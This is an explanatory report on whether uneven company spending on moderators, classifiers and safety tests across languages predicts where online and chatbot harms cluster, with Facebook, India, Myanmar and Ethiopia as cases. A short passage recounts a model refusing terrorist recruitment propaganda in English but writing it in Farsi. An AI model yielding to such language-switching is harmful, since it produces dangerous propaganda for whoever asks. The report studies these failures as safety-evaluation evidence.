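# Predicting where deployed AI harms will cluster from gaps in company investment

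## The prediction and how to test it

Social platforms and chatbots use automated systems to rank posts, place adverts, filter content and answer questions. Companies spend unevenly across languages and countries on safeguards for these systems. An investment gap is a shortfall in those safeguards for one language or region, relative to its number of users or amount of content. Researchers and campaigners often argue that such gaps predict where harm will appear. The argument is plausible, but it needs careful testing because it combines several claims and because people notice harm much more readily in some places than in others.

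### What the money buys

Most of the spending that matters here goes on moderators, on data for training classifiers and on safety tests.

Moderators are people who review content and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules. They cannot read everything users post, so software selects what they see. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes how this works on Facebook and Instagram. After a user reports a post or a model detects it, software sends it to a moderator with the right subject knowledge and language. Meta says it ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule, so that moderators see urgent cases first. If no moderator reads the post's language, the software has no suitable moderator to send it to.

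A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. Developers train it on examples, ideally posts that native speakers have labelled harmful or harmless. Companies used to build a separate classifier for each language and type of harm, according to *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023). Many now adapt one large multilingual model, which learns mostly from English text and handles other languages through their connections to English. This approach covers many languages cheaply, but the model misreads the local usage that moderation depends on. The Basque word *uso* means "dove", which a model may link with peace, but Basque speakers often use it as a homophobic insult. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. Bengali and Vietnamese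 both fall towards that end of the scale.

Moderators and classifiers depend on each other. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that classifiers were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but fairly good at ranking them, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators can therefore review the highest-scoring posts first, though they will waste time on harmless ones if the classifier ranks badly, and even a good ranking is of little use if there are no moderators to review it.

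Safety tests do for chatbots some of what review does for platforms. Testers send a chatbot harmful requests and measure its unsafe-response rate, which is the share of those requests it answers in a harmful way. As an example of the work involved, the joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models in ten languages on five categories of harm, with another model judging the answers and people checking its judgments. A developer that tests only in English will miss failures in other languages. Nicholas and Bhatia describe one that OpenAI's testers caught, in which a model refused to write terrorist recruitment propaganda in English but then wrote it in Farsi.

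Companies fund all this by market because they earn revenue by market. Nicholas and Bhatia also see a free-rider problem: good text in a neglected language would help every developer, so no single company gains much by paying for it. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in detecting harmful content, including a former Meta employee who recalled that "the trust and safety team prioritized the US". The interviewee attributed this to Western revenue and said European regulation also influenced priorities. Facebook's 2020 misinformation budget fits that account, since most of it went to the United States. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, likewise argued in 2021 that business priorities, the threat of regulation and outside pressure drive moderation.

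The size of a gap depends on the denominator. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* divides the number of moderators by the volume of content in each language. By that measure, languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, had on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on Twitter/X.

### Three versions of the prediction

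"Harm clusters where investment is thin" can mean at least three things:

- Total harm is greatest where investment is thin. To check this, researchers need a count of all the harm in each language or region.
- Harm per user is greatest where investment is thin. This needs a rate, so it needs a trustworthy count of users as well as of harm.
- A gap that an observer can see today forecasts harm later. This needs dated evidence of the gap, and outcomes that come after it.

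The total-harm version is the weakest, since languages with more users have more total harm, but it still matters to a regulator with a limited number of inspectors. The per-user version is closer to what people mean when they call the spending unfair. The forecasting version is the most useful and the most demanding, because investment gaps could coincide with high harm per user every year without helping to predict which neglected country will see a sudden rise.

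### A simple accounting model

Two lines of notation help distinguish the quantities in the evidence, but they are not an established theory.

harm = users × harmful items per user × share not stopped

recorded harm = harm × chance of being recorded

"Stopped" means that something kept an item from doing harm, such as a classifier blocking it, a moderator removing it or a chatbot refusing. The second line is included because of recording bias, the distortion that arises when harm is less likely to be noticed or reported in some places than in others.

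In an invented example, Language A has ten times as many users as Language B, and users of both post harmful items at the same rate. The company stops most of the harm in A but little in B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Harmful items per 1,000 users | 2 | 2 |
| Share stopped | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful items not stopped | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Harm per million users | 400 | 1,600 |
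| Chance of being recorded | 50% | 10% |
| Recorded harm per million users | 200 | 160 |

Total harm is greater in A, the well-served language, so the total-harm version of the prediction fails. Harm per user is four times greater in B, so the per-user version holds. But a researcher with only the recorded cases would find slightly more harm per user in A and conclude that investment makes no difference or even makes things worse.

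The ranking flips because the difference in recording (five to one) is larger than the difference in harm (four to one). If one item in eight were on record in B, the two languages would tie. In practice the two differences are linked, because the moderators and local staff who stop harm are often the same people who log it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the chance of recording equals the share of harm stopped, *s*. Recorded harm per user is then proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which peaks when the company stops half of the harm and falls to zero when it stops all of it or when it has no safeguards, since nothing is then recorded.

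In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for chatbots that closely resembles the first line. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Even if a model refuses two kinds of request equally well, the kind that people make more often can cause far more harm.

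Counting harmful items ignores how severe they are, so a nasty joke and a call to murder each count as one. This method also treats the number of harmful items as fixed, but people may well post more abuse once they see that nobody takes it down.

### Measuring the harm

Published figures measure different things, and some of the best-known ones do not measure harm. Prevalence is the share of all content that is harmful, estimated from a representative sample. Exposure is how often users meet harmful content or harmful answers. Prevalence can be low while exposure is high if a ranking system shows a few hateful posts to millions of people. Companies often use "prevalence" for the share of views, which is closer to exposure. The removal rate is the share of harmful items that are gone after a stated time. For example, Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of tweets again after five months.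 A removal rate tends to overstate how much the platform removes, because some people delete their own posts.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a moderation figure. Facebook (2021) reported that over 97% of the hate speech it removed had been found by its systems before any user complained, up from 23.6% when reporting began. The company acknowledged that this rate excludes hate speech it missed. Leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Both figures can be right because the 97% is a share of the posts Facebook removed, not of all hateful posts.

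User reports cannot replace sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that uses daily samples to estimate how many views go to rule-breaking content. Across policies, its estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Thin investment can also lead to over-enforcement, which means removing or restricting content that breaks no rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines a related measure, the share of penalised content that broke the rules, so a precision of 90% means that one penalised item in ten broke no rule. A fair comparison between languages needs the rates of both false alarms and missed violations, because false alarms alone can be badly misleading. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems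 in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if only false alarms are counted. A system that flags nothing in a language raises no false alarms in it. They also found one system that made both kinds of mistake most often in the same language.

### Correlation, before-and-after and forecast

The easiest study to do is a correlation, which ranks languages by investment and by harm and checks whether the rankings match. But languages also differ in many other ways, and some of these differences are confounders, meaning that they affect both the investment and the measured harm, and so create or hide a link between them. Four confounders come up often.

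Conflict makes people post more incitement and makes a country a poor place to sell advertising, so it can produce a strong link between low investment and harm even if moderators achieve nothing. Market size pushes the link with total harm in the opposite direction, because countries with more users attract both more spending and more abuse. Press freedom affects how much harm is recorded, since journalists who can work openly find more of it. They often work in the same rich countries where companies spend most, so the true pattern fades or reverses in the records, as it did in the invented example. Companies also tend to invest in response to harm. If a platform hires a hundred moderators after a massacre, a survey a year later will show many moderators in a country with a terrible history, and a careless reader could conclude that the moderators caused the harm.

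A before-and-after comparison avoids some of this by following one language or country through a change in investment, while its script, size and politics stay roughly the same. But an election or a change of owner can still happen in the same month, and companies seldom change their spending at random. The best cases are natural experiments, in which a change made for outside reasons lets researchers compare outcomes with and without it. If a national law forced a platform to add safeguards in one country but not in a neighbouring one, outcomes in the neighbouring country would show roughly what would have happened without the law.

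Testing the forecast requires ranking languages by investment gap first, then measuring later harm with data that played no part in the ranking. The ranking also has to predict harm better than simpler methods do. If a list of countries at risk of civil war predicts online incitement just as well, the investment gap adds nothing to the prediction. Famous disasters are weak evidence even when the gap clearly came first, because people chose those cases knowing how they ended, and few investigators study neglected languages where no harm occurred.

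A gap in investment can also predict harm without causing it. Suppose companies neglect poor and unstable countries, where violence is more likely regardless of what companies do. The gap would then be a useful warning sign for an aid agency, but a company that hired more moderators to close it might see no improvement.

It helps to decide beforehand what results would count against the prediction. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, does this for a related claim, that safety tests written in English miss harms in a systematic pattern. Gaikwad writes that this claim would lose its premise if the missed harms were spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions. The investment prediction would fail if harm per user showed no relation to investment after accounting for conflict and differences in how harms are recorded, or if a ranking by investment gap predicted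 harm in new data no better than a ranking by past violence.

### What the sources can and cannot show

Leaked documents are the only evidence of some decisions. They can show what a company knew on a given date and how it divided its money, which makes them valuable for testing the forecasting version of the prediction. But a leaker chooses what to copy, and a slide may describe a plan that managers later dropped. Most companies have had no comparable leak, so much of the evidence is about Facebook.

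The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish transparency reports, which provide more regular data. Under Article 42 of the text from the Council of the EU, the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must report the number of people working on moderation in each official language, the accuracy of automated tools in each language, and average monthly users in each member state. Because staff are counted by language and users by country, calculating moderators per user requires converting one into the other. The act covers only the EU's official languages, so it doesn't require reporting on Amharic or Burmese, though some platforms have listed Arabic moderators voluntarily.

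The first transparency reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of the eight largest social platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found problems in every one. A moderator who reads three languages may be counted three times. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. Only Facebook and Instagram gave classifier figures for all 24 official languages. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 1.00 but a recall (the share of violations that the system catches) of 0.52. Nearly all content is harmless, so a classifier can miss half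 of the violations and still classify almost everything correctly.

Moderator headcounts may be losing their value as a measure of investment. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes experiments with more advanced AI systems in enforcement. If those systems work well in a language, the number of moderators could fall without widening the gap. But the gap could widen with no change in headcount if the systems work well only in English.

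A large advantage of testing language models is that researchers can put the same request to the same model in twenty languages before anyone comes to harm. But these tests measure how a model tends to behave under test conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that good results are an unreliable guide to behaviour in real use. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five sets of safety tests and found that scores shift with the details of the procedure. The tests worked reasonably well for concrete harms but much less well for harms that depend on norms or context, and these harms presumably vary most between cultures.

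A low unsafe-response rate can even be a sign of poor service. Gaikwad put 100 harmful requests to a small open model in English and five other languages, then had to drop the requests for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics when asked but produced none in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

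## Facebook's country tiers and its 2020 misinformation budget

Leaked files from Facebook show in unusual detail how one platform divided its safety work between countries. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. Her lawyers then filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The lawyers accused Facebook of misleading investors, and one complaint deals with ethnic violence and weak language coverage.

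The Wall Street Journal reported on some of the documents first. Haugen's lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, and a consortium of 17 American news organisations obtained those copies and published many stories around 25 October 2021. A separate group of European outlets had the same set. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* describes the collection, known as the Facebook Papers, as presentations, research studies, discussion threads and strategy memos. Most people know the papers only through news stories, so when three newspapers give the same figure, they may all be relying on one slide.

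### Two rankings of countries

At the end of 2019, the Facebook staff responsible for preventing harm held a planning meeting called the Civic Summit, where leaders announced which countries would get extra protection around elections in the coming year. Platformer's *The tier list*, by a consortium journalist who read the papers, describes the four tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Election protection |
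|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards of network activity, alerts to local election officials |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| 2 | 22 other countries | No war rooms |
| 3 | Everywhere else | Review of election material only when moderators passed it up |

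Facebook also offered more lasting safeguards in the United States and in some countries it considered at high risk of political violence. It translated the service and its rules into their official languages, built classifiers for hate speech and misinformation in those languages, and employed teams around the clock to respond to hoaxes and incitement. Facebook rated Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk in 2020 but had no misinformation classifiers for them.

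None of those three countries appears in the top two election tiers, so the election tiers and the risk ratings must be separate lists. The label "tier one" can also mislead, because the election list had only five tier one countries, while a project to place language experts had ten. By December 2020 that project had reached six of its ten tier one countries and no tier two countries.

Platformer found that the criteria for dividing up these resources were neither public nor open to outside review. Facebook did publish an outline of the risk ratings once the leak was under way. Sissons and Isaac (2021), in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, explain that staff reviewed the ratings every six months using three sets of factors:

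- Long-term conditions, such as social tensions, human rights and past violence. Staff drew on more than 60 sources, including academic databases of armed conflict.
- How much Facebook's products could affect the country. Staff gave priority to places where a larger share of people used its apps, where use was growing or where offline harm had increased.
- Current events, such as elections, outbreaks of violence and a local risk of atrocities.

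They give no weights, so an outsider could not reproduce the list. Miranda Sissons, then Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that this way of allocating resources followed the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. Under those principles, companies should consider how widespread and severe a harm is and whether they can remedy it. On that view, uneven spending is not a fault if the resources go where the risk is.

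The safeguards also changed more slowly than the ratings. According to one internal note, building hate-speech classifiers and improving enforcement took about a year after a country became a priority. The note's author wanted to reserve classifiers for countries with continuing violence and use rapid-response tools for shorter crises. Staff revised the list every six months, so a country could rise to the top and still have no working classifier at the next two revisions.

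### What the 84% and the 87% measure

The best-known statistic in the Facebook Papers has been reported in two versions. The Washington Post, in a story that News India Times also ran as *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, cited a 2020 summary. In that summary, the United States had 84% of the "global remit/language coverage" for fighting misinformation, and the "Rest of World", which included India, France and Italy, had the other 16%. TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’* gives 87% for the United States and 13% for everyone else, as shares of the "global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation".

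The 87% is therefore a share of working time. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), The Atlantic also read the matching 13% as staff hours, spent moderating misinformation outside the United States. "Classifying" probably means that people were judging whether posts were false, though it could also include work on classifiers. It is less clear what the 84% measures. The Post calls it part of a budget, but "remit" and "language coverage" could refer to money, hours or the places a team covered. Neither story explains how the two pairs of figures relate, so it would be a mistake to average them or treat one as a correction of the other.

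Both figures cover only misinformation. They exclude hate speech, incitement and terrorism, and do not represent Facebook's whole safety budget. Some retellings are less precise than the originals. In *Cross-checking Facebook*, Rochefort and Rogoff describe the 87% as a share of the whole "budget for combating misinformation" and do not mention time.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told the New York Times that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of whom were outside the United States. The objection is reasonable, and the true split was probably less lopsided than 87 to 13. But the gap per user was so large that fact-checkers were unlikely to close it. North Americans made up about 10% of daily users, according to TIME, and the Post puts the United States alone at under 10%. If the American share was exactly 10%, the United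 States got about 47 times as much per daily user as the rest of the world on the Post's figures, and about 60 times as much on TIME's.

Revenue accounts for some of the difference. The United States and Canada brought in nearly half of Facebook's revenue in the second quarter of 2021, according to The Logic (2021). If spending had followed revenue, the split would have been close to even, but the United States got roughly five to seven times as much per dollar earned. The year also matters, because 2020 had a presidential election. Abril (2020) reported in *Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service* that Facebook put warning labels on more than 180 million posts with election misinformation between March and 3 November. In a quieter year, less of the budget might have gone to the United States.

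"Rest of World" is a single number, which is the more serious limitation for predicting harm. It gives no separate share for India, Italy or Ethiopia, so nobody can use it to rank countries and compare the ranking with later harm. Facebook was unwilling to give more detail. Senator Ben Ray Luján asked which five languages American users saw most and how many moderators worked in each. Facebook (2021) replied to the language question that it was "unable to provide this information at this time".

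The company's more general defence was that it had over 40,000 people working on safety and security and reviewed content in over 70 languages. Sissons and Isaac add that it hired moderators in 12 new languages in 2021. A language with two moderators counts towards the 70 as much as one with two thousand, so these figures don't show how much moderation each language got. Haugen similarly told British legislators that most of the languages Facebook claimed to support got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets" (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

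### India's high priority and thin language coverage

Facebook put India, its largest market, in tier zero. It set up large teams for the country's major elections, sent staff to meet activists and surveyed Indian users about misinformation. Anyone predicting harm from a country's tier would have expected India to be among the better protected countries.

The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from a test account. *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021) describes how a Facebook researcher set up an account on 4 February 2019 as a person living in Kerala, in southern India, and for three weeks followed every recommendation to join groups, watch videos and visit pages. The Washington Post instead reported that two employees set up the account as a 21-year-old woman in North India. At first the feed was mostly soft-core pornography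 and harmless posts. Then violence broke out in Kashmir, India launched airstrikes against Pakistan, and the feed filled with anti-Muslim abuse and pictures of corpses. The researcher wrote of seeing more images of dead people in those three weeks than in a lifetime before. An internal memo called the result an "integrity nightmare", and Facebook later said that the test had led it to analyse its recommendation systems more closely.

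The Indian test used a single account that followed an unusual rule during a military crisis, so it gives no estimate of what most Indians saw. It also came ten months before the Civic Summit, so it cannot test the forecast implied by that list. Facebook researchers ran a similar test in the United States with an invented conservative mother in North Carolina called Carol Smith. Recommendations led her to QAnon, a conspiracy movement, within five days. After a week, her feed was full of groups and pages that broke Facebook's rules, including those on hate speech, according to Nieman Lab. The Indian feed was more gruesome, but the American result suggests that recommendations could lead a new user to rule-breaking content even where Facebook spent the most. The Indian test therefore does not isolate the effect of limited language coverage.

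Facebook told the Post that it had introduced a hate-speech classifier for Hindi in 2018, one for Bengali in 2020, and classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. By October 2021, Sissons and Isaac could list hate-speech detection in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, four major languages among the 22 that India officially recognises.

An undated internal study seems to contradict these dates. It examined the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to the governing party, and found that one RSS user had generated more than 30 million views. Some posts in the network compared Muslims to pigs and dogs. The researchers blamed a lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers and wrote that "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". The study may predate 2018, or the researchers may have meant the classifiers for violence and incitement,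 which did not exist until 2021. The second reading fits the passage quoted by CBS News, which concerns posts with violent intent. If it is right, Facebook had Hindi classifiers for one type of harm but not for another, which a simple list of supported languages would not have shown.

Political considerations were also an obstacle. The same researchers had not proposed banning the RSS, "given political sensitivities", and a December 2020 slide deck acknowledged that Facebook routinely made exceptions for powerful people, giving India as an example. Better Hindi classifiers would have found more of these posts, but managers would still have had to decide whether to act against an ally of the government. Facebook responded that its policy teams worked independently and that no single team's opinion outweighed the others.

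The 2020 Delhi riots are a better test of the tiers because they came after the Civic Summit. More than 50 people died, most of them Muslims. The Next Billion Network, a collective of civil society groups, had warned Facebook in several meetings in 2018 and 2019 that hate speech on the platform could set off large-scale communal violence. Its members say that calls to attack Muslims stayed up during the riots even after people flagged them. Facebook says it removed content that praised or supported the violence. The Delhi Minorities Commission, a government body, concluded in July 2020 that hate speech on social media, particularly Facebook, had fuelled the riots, according to the Reuters Institute's *As religious riots grow in India, critics accuse Facebook*. This doesn't show how many rioters saw such posts or whether fewer people would have died without them.

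Language coverage fits the Indian evidence better than the country's tier does. India was in tier zero, which brought war rooms and dashboards that Facebook used around elections. But when the Delhi riots began, Facebook had no classifier for incitement in Hindi, the city's main language.

Much of the extra protection that came with a high tier may have depended on classifiers that Facebook had not built. Sissons and Isaac describe an emergency measure that Facebook used in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, in which it showed a post to fewer people while staff checked whether it broke the rules. The size of the reduction depended partly on the classifier's confidence, so a post with a 50% chance of being hate speech lost more of its audience than one with a 25% chance. If a language has no classifier, staff in a war room have no score to base the reduction on.

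The evidence falls short of a forecast, though. A proper test would compare exposure to hate speech in Bengali before and after the 2020 classifier, with Hindi, which already had a classifier, as the control. The press reports don't include these figures. Some Facebook researchers did consider individual languages within countries. One internal document, quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, estimated that the company was reducing hate speech by perhaps 3% in "many language-country pairs" and was probably having little or no effect on violence.

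### The United States, where Facebook spent most

The unrest in the United States in the winter of 2020–21 suggests that thin investment was not the main cause of harm. The country was in tier zero, its main language had the best classifiers, and it had at least 84% of the misinformation coverage. Yet a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which claimed that the presidential election was fraudulent, gained more than 360,000 members before Facebook banned it on 5 November, and dozens of similar groups stayed up. After the election, a Facebook data scientist noted that posts alleging fraud accounted for 10% of all American views of political content, according to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*. On 6 January, a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol.

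TIME reports that Facebook classed allegations of election fraud as "harmful" but "non-violating", so even moderators who understood the language of these posts had no rule under which to remove them. Nieman Lab reports that the company's own review found staff had judged each group, page and post separately. Most posts broke no rule on their own, and staff failed to recognise the movement as a whole until it was large. More moderators under the same rules would probably have made little difference.

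The timing gives the prediction some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Facebook introduced dozens of emergency measures for the election and withdrew many of them after 6 November. It tried to restore them when the crowd was already at the Capitol. Harm grew after the company relaxed its safeguards, as it would if the safeguards had been working. But the losing candidate was also disputing the result in those weeks, and that alone could have caused the increase. Facebook said that it had planned for unrest until the inauguration and that responsibility lay with those who broke the law and those who incited them.

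The reports do not show that Americans suffered more harm per user than Indians. The data scientist's 10% is a share of views of political posts, and the reports give no matching figure for India. Comparing deaths would suggest the opposite, since more people died in the Delhi riots than at the Capitol. The American case shows only that high spending is not enough to prevent serious harm when the harmful posts break no rule.

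A very large gap in spending may also have produced only a small gap in harm, because Facebook caught so little hate speech overall. One internal study quoted in Haugen's complaints estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of it and was unlikely to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term. If Facebook stopped 5% of hate speech in its best-served language and none in its worst-served language, and users of both posted it at the same rate, harm per user would be only about 5% higher in the worst-served language. Even if the company stopped 20% in the best-served language, the difference would be 25%.

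This calculation may understate what the spending achieved. The 2% is an average, so results in English may have been much better. It also excludes posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer people. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, argued in October 2021 that the better measure was prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen to 0.05%, about half its level three quarters earlier, and Rosen credited the company's work for most of the fall. But a worldwide average can fall even if hate speech becomes more common in one language.

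### Selection and recording

Facebook's spokesperson dismissed the stories as the product of "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". The documents are a selection. Rest of World's *The Facebook Papers reveal staggering failures in the Global South* reports that Haugen, when asked why she had shared them, said she thought the Global South was in danger. That motive would favour documents about neglected countries. She also told the US Senate, in the transcript published as Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), that she knew only the documents she had read and that Facebook had not released the rest of its research. Platformer noticed another bias in that most of the documents came from employees who were trying to fix problems, few of whom would write a memo about a country where nothing had gone wrong.

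These biases matter less for claims about whether a classifier existed than for percentages. Facebook could have corrected a false claim about a classifier, as it did by supplying dates for Hindi and Bengali. Just Security's *SEC Complaints* noted in October 2021 that the figures in the complaints were hard to compare with those executives gave in public, because the two sides framed them differently and the underlying documents were not public. The papers also cover a short period, with the Indian material running from 2019 to March 2021, according to PBS. Meta has since changed its staffing and technology.

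The choice of countries is a harder problem, because Facebook prioritized countries where violence had already happened or seemed likely. Those countries would probably show more harm than the rest even if every safeguard worked. Myanmar became a priority in 2018, after a United Nations report linked Facebook to atrocities there. The risk ratings also drew on databases of past violence, so they are not independent of a forecast based on past violence alone. A fairer test would compare countries with similar histories of conflict but different language coverage.

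Even then, the test would need a measure of harm that did not depend on users' complaints. In May 2019 Facebook decided to make hate speech harder to report, because its review budget was running out and moderators had found that three-quarters of reports concerned posts that broke no rule. Later that year the Next Billion Network found that technical faults were causing Facebook to dismiss valid complaints in Pakistan, Myanmar and India, including some about death threats. Poor translation also discouraged people from complaining. In Pakistan, Facebook had not translated its rules into Urdu and had only reversed the English page to run from right to left. In Afghanistan, users who wanted to report hate speech in January 2021 found only a few of the categories in Pashto, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. A low number of complaints from either country could mean that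 users saw little abuse or that they could not work out how to report it.

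## Myanmar and Ethiopia: few moderators before mass violence

Myanmar and Ethiopia are the best-known cases of mass violence in countries where Facebook had little capacity to review posts. In both, people warned the company before the violence, as a forecast requires. But the lack of moderation may have done little to cause the violence, and a fair test must also count the countries where moderation was similarly lacking and no mass violence followed.

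### Myanmar, 2012 to 2018

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The government denies most of them citizenship, and they had been persecuted for decades before Facebook spread rapidly through the country. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone operators then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, and many people there used no other site.

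The moderator numbers in this timeline come from Reuters and from Facebook's own statements. Most of the figures on violence come from the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018).

| Year | What Facebook had in place | Warnings | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Mostly English-speaking reviewers; reporting tools in English | Film-maker Aela Callan meets a Facebook vice president, November 2013 | Attacks in Rakhine State, June and October 2012; at least 192 dead |
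| 2014 | One Burmese-speaking moderator, in Dublin | Researcher Matt Schissler sends examples; the government tries to reach Facebook in July | Riots in Mandalay, July; two dead |
| 2015 | About four Burmese-speaking moderators | Schissler and the entrepreneur David Madden give talks at Facebook's headquarters | No comparable outbreak |
| 2016 | More Burmese speakers, number unpublished | Madden's technology hub keeps reporting faults | Army operations from October; 87,000 Rohingya flee |
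| 2017 | Number unpublished | Local groups report inflammatory messages in September | Army campaign from 25 August; about 725,000 flee within a year |
| 2018 | About 60 Burmese-speaking moderators by June, 99 by November | UN investigators criticise Facebook in March and August | Rohingya continue to flee, about 1,700 a month |

In 2015, Facebook had about 1.8 million users in Myanmar for each Burmese-speaking moderator. By June 2018, it had 18 million users there, or about 300,000 per moderator. Reuters gives no figures for August 2017, when the worst violence began, so the ratio at that time is unclear.

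Facebook knew about the gap. Its own employees told activists how few Burmese speakers it had, in a private Facebook group set up to discuss hate speech. The activists also gave specific warnings, including one about a Burmese page whose title promised genocide against Muslims. Facebook removed the page. Callan says the vice president put her in touch with several colleagues, none of whom could deal with the problem. Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for Asia Pacific, later told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond". Amnesty International, researching *The Social Atrocity* (2022), asked Meta what it had done after the Mandalay riots. Meta replied that it could not discuss the years before 2017 because of litigation.

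But the warnings Reuters describes were about hate speech and faulty reporting tools, and none gave a date or probability for a massacre. People who followed Myanmar's politics had also seen the danger without counting moderators. According to the UN mission, human rights observers had warned of a catastrophe for decades. The moderator gap came before the violence, but knowing about it may have added little to what specialists already feared.

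### Ethiopia before and during the Tigray war

Ethiopia has more than 70 languages. Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya are among the most widely spoken. In November 2020, war broke out between the federal government and the leaders of Tigray, a northern region. By some estimates the war killed several hundred thousand people, many of them through hunger and lack of medical care.

| Year | What Facebook had in place | Warnings | Violence |
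|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No misinformation classifier for the country | Facebook's staff rate Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk | War begins in Tigray, November |
| 2021 | An emergency measure that shows suspect posts to fewer people during review | Researcher Berhan Taye and volunteers flag posts, many of which stay up, according to the National Endowment for Democracy | War spreads to neighbouring regions |
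| 2022 | By Meta's account, continuing work on detection in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya | Lawsuit filed in Kenya, December | Ceasefire agreement, November |

Facebook did not publish how many moderators read each of Ethiopia's languages, so we can't calculate the number of users per moderator. The risk rating is better evidence of a forecast, because staff made it for their own planning rather than to explain a disaster afterwards. But it came late. According to an estimate in one internal note, classifiers took about a year to build once a country became a priority. If that was right, a team that started at any time in 2020 would probably have finished after the war began, though hiring moderators might have been quicker.

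The lawsuit in Kenya concerns both the wider conflict and the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor who lived in Bahir Dar, in the Amhara region. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts named him and made accusations that his family says were false. Gunmen shot him dead outside the family home that November. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts and that Facebook did not act until after the killing. Abrham brought the case in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to change how it ranks posts, hire more moderators and pay into a fund for victims. Meta says its rules forbid hate speech and incitement and that it invests heavily in enforcing them.

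In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, rejecting Meta's objection that the court had no jurisdiction over an American company. The court did not decide whether the posts contributed to Meareg's death. A full trial could produce valuable evidence, because a court can order a company to disclose when users reported a post, who reviewed it and whether the reviewer could read it.

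Amnesty also discusses Meareg's killing in its 2023 report on Ethiopia. It argues that Facebook's ranking spread hatred of Tigrayans, that moderation failed to contain it, and that Meta therefore contributed to human rights abuses.

### Whether more moderators would have removed the posts

In Myanmar, some posts clearly stayed up because reviewers could not read them. A former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that when the team saw hate speech in Burmese, they would answer, "I don't know the language". Chris Tun, a consultant who helped the government report false stories after the Mandalay riots, said officials had to translate the Burmese posts into English for Facebook.

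Facebook's rules already banned most of the posts in Reuters' investigation. By August 2018, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. Some had been online for as long as six years. Reuters showed Facebook several of the worst, and the company agreed that all of them broke its rules. By contrast, most posts in the American election groups broke no rule.

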